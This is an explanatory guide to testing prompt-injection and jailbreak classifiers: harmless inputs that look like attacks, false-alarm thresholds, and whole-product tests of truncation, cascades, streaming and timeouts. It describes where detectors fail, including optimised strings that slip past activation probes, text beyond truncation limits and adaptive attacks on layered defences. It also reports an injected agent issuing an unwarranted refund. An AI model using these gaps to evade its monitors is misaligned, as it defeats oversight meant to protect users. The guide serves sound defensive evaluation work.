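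A flat curve can also mislead, because the tester may have run out of ideas. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the automated search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, but people succeeded in every scenario where it had failed.

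## Which harmless inputs should the test contain, and where should the threshold be set?

A classifier that flags everything catches every attack, so a hard test also needs harmless inputs that are easy to mistake for attacks. It needs a separate sample of ordinary traffic because the difficult inputs don't measure how often the classifier will interrupt a typical user. The classifier's owner decides what share of ordinary traffic it may wrongly flag, sets the threshold to match, and then measures how many attacks the classifier still catches.

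### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Attackers use words like "ignore" and "override", but so do programmers and accountants at work. A classifier that has learned to react to these words will also react to harmless inputs that contain them. The table lists some kinds of harmless input that are difficult to classify.

| Harmless input | Example | Why a classifier may flag it |
|---|---|---|
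| Security writing | A news article that quotes an injection | It contains the words of a real attack |
| Code and configuration | A script that deletes temporary files | It consists largely of commands |
| Biology questions | A student asks how a virus enters a cell | Dangerous requests use the same vocabulary |
| Business records | An invoice with a note asking the accounts team to correct the due date | It gives somebody an instruction |
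| Role-play | A language learner asks the model to act as a grumpy landlord | Many jailbreaks use role-play |
| Tool results | A message confirming a password change | The classifier may have trained on little text in this format |
| Long documents | An annual report | Any one of thousands of phrases may set off the classifier |

The right mix of harmless inputs depends on the product. If it browses the web, the test should include writing about security. When Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases typical of injections, they got 31,206 matches but confirmed only 15,387 as injections. The harmless matches included tutorials, documentation, source code and news articles. For a general assistant, the test should include many biology questions, as Anthropic's trouble with Fable 5 showed.

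Business records such as invoices are easy to overlook because they don't seem suspicious. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* tests them by putting harmless and hostile instructions into the same kinds of document. For example, a harmless note might ask a person to correct a date, and a hostile one might tell the model to reveal its hidden instructions. Both types appear inside the document and after it, so a rule based only on an instruction's position is right 54.4% of the time. The deepset classifier flagged every harmless instruction of this kind.

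Testers can use the same design elsewhere by pairing each difficult harmless input with an attack that has a similar format and vocabulary. A classifier can't do well on both by reacting to the format or a few words. The pairs also help prevent the opposite mistake of teaching a classifier that anything resembling a security tutorial is safe. An attacker could exploit that mistake by hiding an injection in a tutorial.

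Length needs its own examples. In *PIShield* (2025), several detectors had extremely high false-positive rates (FPRs) on long harmless documents.

### NotInject and its successors

The best-known test of this kind is NotInject, which Li and Liu (2024) introduced in *InjecGuard*. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. The same model then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining "trigger words", and the researchers checked the sentences by hand. NotInject contains 339 prompts, 113 for each number of trigger words.

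None of the four open detectors in the original comparison classified more than 60% of the harmless NotInject prompts correctly, so each flagged at least 40% of them. Li and Liu's comparison of these results to random guessing is misleading because a program that flags nothing would score 100%. A NotInject score therefore means little without a true-positive rate (TPR) beside it. LakeraGuard, a commercial detector, and Llama Guard 3 did well on NotInject but were weaker at catching attacks.

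Newer models have mostly improved. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms on NotInject for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, or for Google's ShieldGemma. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. These are general safety models that look for many kinds of harmful content, so their low rates may partly reflect low sensitivity to injections. Dedicated injection detectors can still do badly. Biswas found that, at thresholds meant to allow 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts, ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of NotInject and two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and 13%.

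NotInject's prompts are short and artificial, and developers can train against them. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) therefore includes two sets of difficult harmless prompts. One has 872 real prompts about security, instructions or model behaviour from public collections, and the other has 600 that Shire and Kim wrote to resemble attacks. A DeBERTa-v3 classifier that they trained flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31.4% of the difficult real ones and 48.1% of those written to resemble attacks.

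They then added 419 difficult harmless prompts in the style of the written ones to the training data and retrained. The table shows the false positive rate (FPR) before and after.

| Classifier | Written prompts, before | Written prompts, after | Real prompts, before | Real prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

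For the DeBERTa classifier, the extra training did almost nothing for real users' prompts, so a developer who looked only at the written prompts would wrongly think the problem was solved. Using between 100 and 419 extra examples made no consistent difference to the real prompts. Shire and Kim didn't try adding difficult real prompts to the training data, which might work better.

Some false positives come from how people phrase requests. The DeBERTa classifier flagged 59.1% of the real prompts that told the model to play a role, imagine a situation or run something, compared with 24.7% of the others. Vocabulary can also cause false positives. A simple keyword filter caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the difficult harmless prompts.

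The labels for these prompts need checking, because an attack mislabelled as harmless counts as a false alarm when the classifier correctly flags it. Two people independently labelled 200 of Shire and Kim's prompts. They agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases, but on whether it was related to security in only 151 (75.5%). The FPR for the whole set is therefore more trustworthy than the FPRs for individual topics.

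### Why two harmless sets?

A difficult set shows which legitimate tasks a classifier disrupts, and whether a new version disrupts them less. It can't show how many users will notice. For that, the owner also needs the share of difficult requests in real traffic:

overall FPR = (1 − d) × FPR on ordinary inputs + d × FPR on difficult inputs

where d is the share of harmless traffic that is difficult. Suppose a product's users behave like the people who wrote Shire and Kim's ordinary and real difficult prompts. If 2% of harmless requests are difficult, the DeBERTa classifier's overall FPR is about 1.8%. If a security company buys the product and half its requests are difficult, the FPR is about 16%.

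A sample of traffic measures the overall FPR directly, so nobody has to define "difficult" or estimate d. But the average can hide a group of users for whom the product barely works. An FPR of 1.8% looks tolerable even though the classifier is blocking nearly a third of security-related requests. Averaging the FPRs from the traffic sample and the set of difficult requests would produce a number that describes neither ordinary users nor difficult requests.

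The traffic sample has to come from the point where the classifier will be deployed. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared false alarms on ordinary text (emails, web pages and software documentation) with false alarms on harmless tool results. To ensure the tool results were harmless, the study replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, without attacks. The table shows false-positive rates at each detector's default threshold.

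| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo tool results | τ-bench tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

An owner who tested only on ordinary text would choose ProtectAI v2 over Sentinel, which would be a serious mistake for an agent that reads tool results. The best harmless inputs for testing such an agent's classifier are the product's own tool results, because the agent can hardly do its job if the classifier keeps blocking them. Tool results from other sources are still better than none, because a detector that often raised false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other.

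PIGuard's result also shows that a fix for false alarms on trigger words can be narrow. PIGuard gives the same scores as InjecGuard, which Li and Liu trained specifically to avoid those false alarms. Yet it gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a tool's message that a password had been updated.

### The threshold rule

To set a threshold, the owner first chooses a false-alarm budget, the largest acceptable FPR. The owner can base it on the number of false alarms that users and staff can tolerate. For a product that handles a million requests a day, tolerating 10,000 false alarms a day gives a budget of 1%, while tolerating only 500 gives 0.05%.

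The owner then runs the classifier on a sample of harmless traffic and takes the score that only the allowed share of inputs exceeds. Tehabsim and colleagues write this as

threshold = Q(1 − α)

where α is the budget and Q(1 − α) is the score below which a share 1 − α of the harmless inputs fall. With 1,000 harmless inputs and a budget of 1%, the classifier may flag 10. The owner sorts the scores from highest to lowest, sets the threshold at the 11th highest and flags anything above it. Here are some rows from an invented example, with the results for 200 attacks.

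| Rank of harmless score | Threshold | Harmless inputs flagged | Measured FPR | Attacks caught | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.95 | 1 | 0.1% | 70 | 35% |
| 5th | 0.88 | 4 | 0.4% | 104 | 52% |
| 11th | 0.71 | 10 | 1.0% | 136 | 68% |
| 51st | 0.42 | 50 | 5.0% | 170 | 85% |

The 1% budget gives a threshold of 0.71 and a TPR of 68%. The threshold does not depend on the attacks, so adding easier or harder ones would change the measured TPR but not the number of false alarms.

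Sometimes no usable threshold fits the false-positive budget. If 15 of the 1,000 harmless inputs share the highest possible score, the owner must either flag all 15 or flag nothing. Moving the threshold can't separate inputs with the same score, but retraining may spread the scores out.

A few mislabelled inputs with high scores can also distort the threshold. If five of the ten highest-scoring "harmless" inputs are real attacks that nobody noticed, the threshold will be too high. Reviewers should therefore read the highest-scoring inputs before accepting a threshold, even if they can't read the whole sample.

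### Leaving a margin for chance

A threshold that flags exactly 1% of a sample won't flag exactly 1% of future traffic, even if the traffic stays the same. The 1,000 inputs may happen to include unusually few that score highly. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) points out that matching the sample's FPR to the budget doesn't reliably keep the true FPR within budget. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes a stricter rule that chooses the threshold by its rank among the harmless scores.

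If k of n harmless scores lie above the threshold, the chance that the true FPR exceeds α is at most the chance of getting k or fewer flags when each input has a chance α of a flag:

P(true FPR > α) ≤ Σ C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j), for j from 0 to k

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of n. With 1,000 inputs and a 1% budget, the chance of going over the budget is 58% with ten flags, about 7% with five, and about 3% with four. An owner who wants to be at least 95% sure of staying within the budget can allow at most four flags.

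In the invented example, that raises the threshold from 0.71 to 0.88 and cuts the TPR from 68% to 52%. A larger harmless sample allows a proportionally smaller margin. With 10,000 inputs, the owner can allow 83 flags out of a nominal 100. Harmless traffic is usually plentiful, so collecting more of it is a better way to gain confidence than missing another 32 of every 200 attacks.

### Which data should set the threshold?

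Developers should set the threshold using ordinary traffic rather than difficult inputs. A threshold that allows only 1% false alarms on a set full of quoted attacks will usually be so high that many real attacks pass. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three classifiers they trained, and none kept false alarms on the real difficult prompts below 10% while still performing well on the ordinary test. The lowest false-alarm rate the DeBERTa classifier could reach averaged 22.6%. In one training run, it gave nearly a third of the difficult set scores of at least 0.9, so a small threshold adjustment couldn't fix those errors.

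Setting the threshold by starting from a limit on misses can cause too many false alarms. *From Detection to Decision* aimed for a GPT-5.5 judge that would miss almost nothing, and chose a threshold at which it caught every attack in the 1,000 examples used for adjustment. At that threshold, the judge also flagged 98.6% of the harmless ones. An owner can use a limit on misses to decide whether a classifier is good enough, but also needs a limit on false alarms to keep the product usable.

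The threshold must also be set and tested on separate data. Otherwise the measured FPR will automatically match the budget, and the test won't show whether the threshold works on new inputs. A chatbot's owner could set the threshold on one week's traffic and measure the FPR on the next week's.

A test that covers several datasets should use the same threshold for all of them. Setting a separate threshold for each dataset makes a classifier look better than it is, because after release the threshold can't be adjusted to the dataset each request resembles. Goehausen and Sousa chose one threshold with an FPR of at most 1% and used it on all 16 of their benchmarks. When they compared their detector with a competitor's, they adjusted their own threshold to match the competitor's published FPR. Otherwise, a detector can appear better at catching attacks simply because it flags more inputs overall.

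### PromptShield and very small budgets

Few early benchmarks tested detectors at the low FPRs that a busy product needs. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for that purpose and reports results at FPRs from 1% down to 0.05%. Its harmless inputs include ordinary chatbot conversations and the structured prompts that applications send to a model, because a classifier run by a model provider receives both. Jacob and colleagues also trained their own detectors on a separate part of the benchmark. The table shows results on roughly 24,000 test examples.

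| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa-v3 | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

The better detector can change with the false-positive rate (FPR) allowed. InjecGuard caught more attacks than Prompt Guard at an FPR of 1%, but fewer at 0.1%. Ranking them by AUROC would have put Prompt Guard first in both cases. Similarly, in *From Detection to Decision*, a GPT-5.5 judge had the highest AUROC, 0.897, but caught 8.4% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. A decision model called Jev had an AUROC of 0.871 and caught 12.5% at the same FPR. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) found no single type of detector that was best in every setting.

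A published TPR may not carry over to other data, even at the same FPR. Meta had reported that Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, but the figure in PromptShield was 12.8%. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, both at an FPR of 1%. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA.

PromptShield's detectors probably have an advantage on their own benchmark. The training and test attacks use different texts and wording, but many follow the same four basic methods, and none is an optimised attack. Jacob and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test data, and say they should have used separate data. The detector that achieved 65.3% would therefore probably do worse against unfamiliar attacks. The comparison between older detectors is still useful because none of them had an obvious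 advantage.

### When a threshold moves to new data

Setting a threshold assumes that future harmless inputs will resemble the sample used to set it. Jacob and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds on application prompts and applying them to chatbot conversations. A threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms gave 1.61% on the conversations for a detector trained on both kinds of data, and 2.15% for one trained only on application prompts. At the strictest setting, 0.05%, training on both kinds made the threshold much more dependable, giving 0.06% false alarms rather than 0.32%.

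*Beyond AUROC*, the November 2026 study of detectors that read a model's internal signals, reports much larger errors. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four such detectors on four language models, along with a simpler detector that looks for improbable text. They set each threshold for an FPR of 5% using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on real users' prompts from two collections, ToxicChat and WildChat.

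On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% false positive budget. Chance can't explain most of the gap, because an unlucky sample of 200 prompts might push the true rate to only about 9%, and many results were higher. A ToxicChat sample of the same size gave a lower false positive rate, so the type of prompt mattered more than the number of prompts.

The table gives results for one detector, MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. All FPRs are for ToxicChat, and the TPRs are averages over twelve attack families with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

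| Model guarded | FPR, 5% threshold from curated prompts | FPR, 5% threshold from real prompts | Average TPR, 5% budget | Average TPR, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% |

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts fixed the false alarms, but the detector then missed many attacks it had caught only by flagging too much. On Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks with the curated threshold and 57.0% with the realistic one. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best average for any of the four internal detectors was 41.6%, from a simple probe on Llama 3 with an average AUROC of 0.938.

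### A good average can hide a missed family

The averages hide how rarely MTK caught attacks that add an optimised string to a request. At the 5% budget, it caught only 11.4% of them on Llama 2 and 0.2% on Llama 3, despite AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.918. The string caused these misses. In a larger set of 850 requests, MTK on Llama 3 caught 96.9% without the string and 0.7% with it.

Such gaps weren't unique to MTK. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a TPR below 20%. The detector of improbable text caught every attack with an optimised string on three of the four models, even at the 1% budget, but its average TPR over all families was at most 17.1% at that budget. It could usefully supplement an internal detector but not replace one.

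The obvious remedy is to add examples of the missed attacks to the detector's reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with ones that resembled the optimised-string attacks, then set the threshold again. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts instead. The table compares the TPRs at the 5% budget.

| Model guarded | Optimised strings, ordinary replacements | Optimised strings, similar replacements | Other eleven families, ordinary replacements | Other eleven families, similar replacements |
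|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The change was worth making on Llama 2, and probably on Llama 3 and Vicuna, where the detector lost six or seven points on the other attack families. On Mistral, the detector lost most of its ability to catch the other families and gained nothing. A developer who tested only the family they were trying to detect better would see the improvement on Llama 3 but miss the loss on the other families. After any change to a classifier, testers therefore need to reset the threshold and rerun every attack family.

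These numbers don't describe the best classifiers of late 2026. The four models are small, open and several years old, and some of the detectors are adaptations that may not perform as well as the originals. Companies may now have better detectors and far more traffic to train them on. But the attacks weren't adaptive, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The labels also show which prompts were attacks, not which attacks succeeded. When the researchers checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had called harmful, only 3 gave help that someone could act on.

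### What to report

The main results should be the false positive rate on fresh harmless traffic and the true positive rate for each attack family at the same threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues also recommend this, with AUROC as supporting information. The false positive rate for each kind of difficult harmless input should appear beside the main results.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| False-alarm budget | 1% |
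| Threshold | 0.88, set on 1,000 harmless requests from March |
| FPR on ordinary traffic | 0.7% of 20,000 harmless requests from April |
| FPR on difficult inputs | Security articles 18%, code 4%, biology questions 27% |
| TPR by attack family | Fiction 83%, rare languages 61%, codes 12% |

These results show that the classifier stays within its false-positive limit, but that it will wrongly flag many harmless requests from biologists and let most coded harmful requests through. A reader could not learn any of this from an AUROC of 0.95 alone.

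## What changes when the classifier is tested inside the whole product?

A classifier that passes a test on its own can still fail inside a product. The product may send it only part of a text, leave out information it needs, or act before the classifier returns a result, so that a flag comes too late to prevent harm. An attack that the classifier misses may also fail because the product's model refuses it. Testers therefore need to attack the finished product as well as the classifier.

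### Long inputs

When a text exceeds a detector's length limit, the product has to truncate it or split it into pieces. If the product sends only the first 512 tokens of a 5,000-token report, the detector can't catch an instruction on the last page. If attackers place instructions at random positions in such reports, about 90% of the instructions will be outside the text the detector receives.

If the product splits the text into pieces, overlapping them reduces the risk of dividing an attack between two. If each piece has 1,000 tokens and starts 750 after the previous one, any attack of up to 250 tokens appears whole in at least one piece. Splitting also makes false alarms more likely, because the product usually acts on the highest-scoring piece. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per piece, a harmless document of 100 pieces has about a 9.5% chance of being flagged if the errors are independent.

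A probe doesn't need to split the text, but it has to combine the activations for every token into one score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compared several ways of doing this on requests for help with cyberattacks. The long texts were mostly code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged |
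|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest-scoring group of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A test on short attacks would have shown a gap of only about five points between the best and worst methods. On long texts, averaging the token scores hides a few hostile tokens among many harmless ones, while relying on single tokens fails because a very long text nearly always contains one with a high score.

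Commercial services have their own input limits, which can change. Google Cloud once gave a limit of 2,000 tokens for detecting injections and jailbreaks with its Model Armor classifier, and warned that accuracy fell beyond it without any error message. It raised the limit to 10,000 in July 2025, according to its *Model Armor release notes*, and has also published a figure of 65,536. When a text is over the limit and the service finds nothing malicious, it returns "SKIP_DETECTION". A product that blocks only when the service reports a match will treat that text as clean.

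### Missing context

Fomin found that some detectors can't accept tool definitions. Omitting smaller pieces of context also affects results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* includes Sheltron, a detector that accepts a label for the source of each text. Changing that label from "other" to "tool result" reduced its false positive rate on harmless τ-bench results from 85.6% to 4.4%. Adding the user's request raised the rate to 69.7%, although Sheltron's developers had not documented that use.

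Formatting can have a similar effect. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's tool results cut PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed its TPR. Testers should therefore send a recognisable harmless text through every input channel of the product, such as user messages, web pages and tool results. They can check in the classifier's log whether each text arrived complete and with the right label.

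### False alarms over a whole task

An agent may read dozens of items in one task, and a false alarm on any of them can interrupt it. At an FPR of 0.1% per item, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 harmless items is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 = 4.9%

so the classifier interrupts about one task in 20. To interrupt only 1% of tasks, it would need an FPR of about 0.02% per item.

The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, but they can cluster because one tool may produce many similar results. On AgentDojo, where tasks averaged 3.5 tool results, ProtectAI v2's false positive rate of 30.1% would have stopped 69.1% of tasks, close to what the formula predicts. On τ-bench, its rate was 66.9%. The formula predicts that this would stop about 92% of tasks with the average number of results, but the measured figure was 80.3%. It is therefore safer for an owner to count interrupted tasks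 directly.

### Cascades

A cascade saves money by running a cheap classifier on everything and a more accurate one on whatever the first flags. If the product blocks only what both stages flag, the cascade can't catch an attack that the first stage missed. Suppose the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second flags 90% of the attacks it receives. Together they catch

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

Out of 1,000 attacks, the first stage misses 50 and the second misses 95 of the remaining 950, so 145 get through. The second stage reduces false alarms. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless inputs and the second flags 4% of those, the overall false positive rate is 0.2%. The second classifier, which needs more compute, runs on only about 5% of traffic.

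The second stage's rates must come from inputs that the first stage flagged. The harmless inputs in that group are probably harder to classify than average, so a second stage with an FPR of 4% on ordinary traffic may do much worse on them. Likewise, if the second stage's 90% TPR came from all attacks instead of only those passed on, the cascade's TPR could be anywhere from 85% to 90%.

*PGuard* (2026) describes a cascade of this kind, in which a reasoning model reviews only flagged content, and Anthropic uses a cascade to protect Claude. Google's researchers tested a different kind, in which a probe blocked or allowed the clear cases itself and passed only uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Errors were lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of cases, although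 the uncertainty in this result was large. An attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless still gets through.

### Do two defences miss the same attacks?

A product can also run two defences side by side and block anything that either flags. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, they miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% together. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the combination still misses 10%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two defences that read the same input:

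joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With two miss rates of 10%, a correlation of 0.43 gives a joint miss rate of 4.9%, nearly five times the independent figure.

Yang (2026) found this kind of correlation in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, which tested defences that check an agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. Both missed the same 5.2% of actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed more on its own, 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, about what independent errors would produce.

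The best addition to a product may therefore be a weaker defence that works differently from the existing ones. Improving one defence may also add nothing to the product as a whole. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but caught no dangerous action that any group of three judges had missed. Yang did not use adaptive attacks, and an attacker who knows the rules can avoid them. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a collection they were not designed for.

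Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks on seven defences around a small open model. In every comparison the data could support, attacks beat the complete system more often than tests of the individual defences had suggested. The complete system also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% suggested by the individual tests. Some of the overlap in the defences' failures occurs because some forbidden requests are easier to get answered whichever defence is in place. Testers can't work out how well a combination performs from separate scores, so they need to attack the combination.

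### Output that arrives word by word

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. If a classifier waits for the full answer, the user may already have read the forbidden part, but if it checks every token, it has to judge fragments. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking each sentence as a compromise. According to *FreoStream* (2026), classifiers that can't see what comes next flag harmless discussion of sensitive subjects and become worse at stopping jailbreaks.

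AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes that customers can choose between. In synchronous mode, the service scans each piece of an answer before showing it. In asynchronous mode, users see the text immediately and the service stops the answer if it finds a problem. Microsoft guarantees a signal from its streaming filter within about 1,000 characters of the violating text, which is long enough for a short set of instructions. Cisco checks unfinished answers using only text patterns, not its language-model judge, so testing the judge on complete answers would not show how well those checks work.

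A streaming test has to score timing as well as detection. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared the point where each classifier stepped in with the first unsafe token, which people had marked in 300 answers. Two existing classifiers tended to stop answers before anything unsafe had appeared. An ordinary TPR would count these early stops as successes, but a classifier that stops too early may be reacting to innocent words.

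### Delay, cost and timeouts

Published delays for 2026 detectors range from about a millisecond to ten seconds. The fastest in the table, from *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), uses simple word features. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a small language model that writes a short explanation before its verdict. The slowest, *AgentWatcher* (2026), reasons about what caused an agent's next action. The last column assumes the product checks 50 items one after another.

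| Detector | Conditions | Delay per check | Delay for 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word features | Email of 100–500 words, laptop without a GPU | 0.9–2.9 ms | Up to 0.15 seconds |
| Small language model | One request at a time | 404 ms (median) | 20 seconds |
| Same model, faster software | One request at a time | 293 ms (median) | 15 seconds |
| AgentWatcher | Full reasoning | About 10 seconds | Over 8 minutes |

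The small language model took 37 ms per item when it processed 32 at once. That figure helps an owner estimate computing costs, but a user waiting for one answer experiences the 404 ms delay, and 5% of requests took longer than 513 ms. *AgentWatcher* recommends checking only risky actions, such as running commands or using passwords, so testers must also attack the list of risky actions.

Heavy traffic can make these delays much longer or exhaust a quota. Google Cloud mentions a quota of up to 1,200 Model Armor requests a minute per project, which customers can ask to raise. A million user requests a day averages 694 a minute, so checking only the requests keeps the average under the quota. Checking each answer as well raises the average to 1,389, which is over the quota even without accounting for peak hours.

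When a check takes too long, the product must either let the text through or block it. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting services, gives each call to Microsoft's content-safety service five seconds by default. If the call takes longer, MuleSoft rejects the request unless the customer has chosen to let it through.

Suppose 1% of checks time out in a product with a million harmless requests a day. If the product blocks every request whose check times out, it refuses 10,000 harmless requests a day, ten times as many as an FPR of 0.1% would. Letting those requests through instead lowers a TPR of 90% to 89.1%, if timeouts affect attacks and harmless requests equally. The loss could be larger, because long texts may be more likely to time out and attackers can make theirs long.

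A time limit on each call may not limit the total delay. The software in *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* splits text into pieces of at most 10,000 characters and checks them one after another, with no overall deadline. A 500,000-character document needs 50 calls. If each call takes a fifth of a second, the user waits ten seconds, even though no call has come close to timing out.

### Detecting an attack and preventing harm

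Testers need the attack success rate to see how much harm a classifier prevents, because the true positive rate (TPR) doesn't measure this. The attack success rate is the share of attacks on the whole product that achieve their goal, such as sending a file to a stranger. Testers define the goal before the test and then check what happened, because an agent's final message may not mention the harm.

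Here are invented results for 1,000 injections against an email assistant that would obey 30% of them if it had no classifier.

| Classifier's response | Injections | Harm done |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the injection in time | 850 | 0 |
| Flags it after the assistant has acted | 50 | 15 |
| Misses it | 100 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 45 |

The classifier's TPR is 90%, but the attack success rate is 4.5% because the model ignores most of the injections it reads. The classifier prevented 255 (85%) of the 300 injections that would otherwise have succeeded. To measure this, testers need to run the same attacks with the classifier switched off. Otherwise they may credit the classifier with stopping attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

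Testers also need a rule for scoring referrals to a human reviewer. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a reviewer, and counting referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions. A referral should count as prevention only if the product holds the action until the reviewer answers.

Timing matters especially for agents, because an injection may take effect several steps after the agent reads it. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that issued an unwarranted refund of $3,612.59 three steps after reading a false record, then completed the rest of its report normally. The paper tests checkers that run just before each action with lasting effects and decide whether to block it. The paper's own checker, running on Claude Sonnet 5, blocked 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and 6% to 8%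 of other actions.

In about 88% of runs replaying recorded attacks, the classifier's first block was on an action that advanced the attack. Liu and colleagues treat this as a measure of opportunities to intervene, not of harm prevented. A recording can't show whether the agent would have stopped after the block or found another way to do the same thing.

### Operating conditions to test

Testers can use the same attacks and harmless inputs in each of these tests, so that any change in the results comes from the operating conditions.

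| Condition | Test | Results to record |
|---|---|---|
| Peak load | Send traffic at the busiest expected rate, then at twice that rate | Typical and slowest delays, share of checks that time out |
| Classifier failure | Slow the service down, return errors, then switch it off | What the product lets through or blocks, and whether staff get an alert |
| Long content | Put each attack at the start, middle and end of increasingly long texts | TPR by length and position, FPR by length |
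| Other languages | Use attacks and harmless text that fluent speakers have written or checked | TPR and FPR for each language |
| Model update | Run the old and new versions on the same inputs | Changes in TPR, FPR and attack success rate |

An update to the protected model can matter as much as an update to the classifier. The new model may obey injections that the old one ignored, and a probe trained on the old model's activations may stop working. The model also sometimes changes without the owner's knowledge. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus as a judge but received an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was the version name recorded with each call, so owners should log that name and check it.

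Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, argues for testing safeguards in each language separately. Language can also affect whether a document fits within a classifier's token limit, because many tokenisers use more tokens for the same content in some languages than in English. A translated document may lose its last page even if the English version fits and the classifier handles both languages equally well.

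## How much testing is enough to justify release?

A developer has done enough testing when a classifier too weak to release would almost certainly have failed the tests. This can take thousands of attacks, and many more if the attacks resemble one another. The developer should also decide before testing which results would stop the release, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards.

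### What a clean result proves

Suppose a classifier catches all 3,000 attacks in a test. If it misses each attack with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^3,000

A classifier that misses 0.1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of catching all 3,000 attacks in a test. With a higher miss rate, the chance is even smaller, so a tester who sees no misses can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. For a test of n attacks with no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

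*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives more exact figures: 299 clean tests for a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Kaur writes about harmful answers from AI models, but the arithmetic is the same for attacks that a classifier misses. Every miss raises the number of attacks needed.

| Misses in the test | Upper limit on the miss rate | Attacks needed to support "below 0.1%" |
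|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
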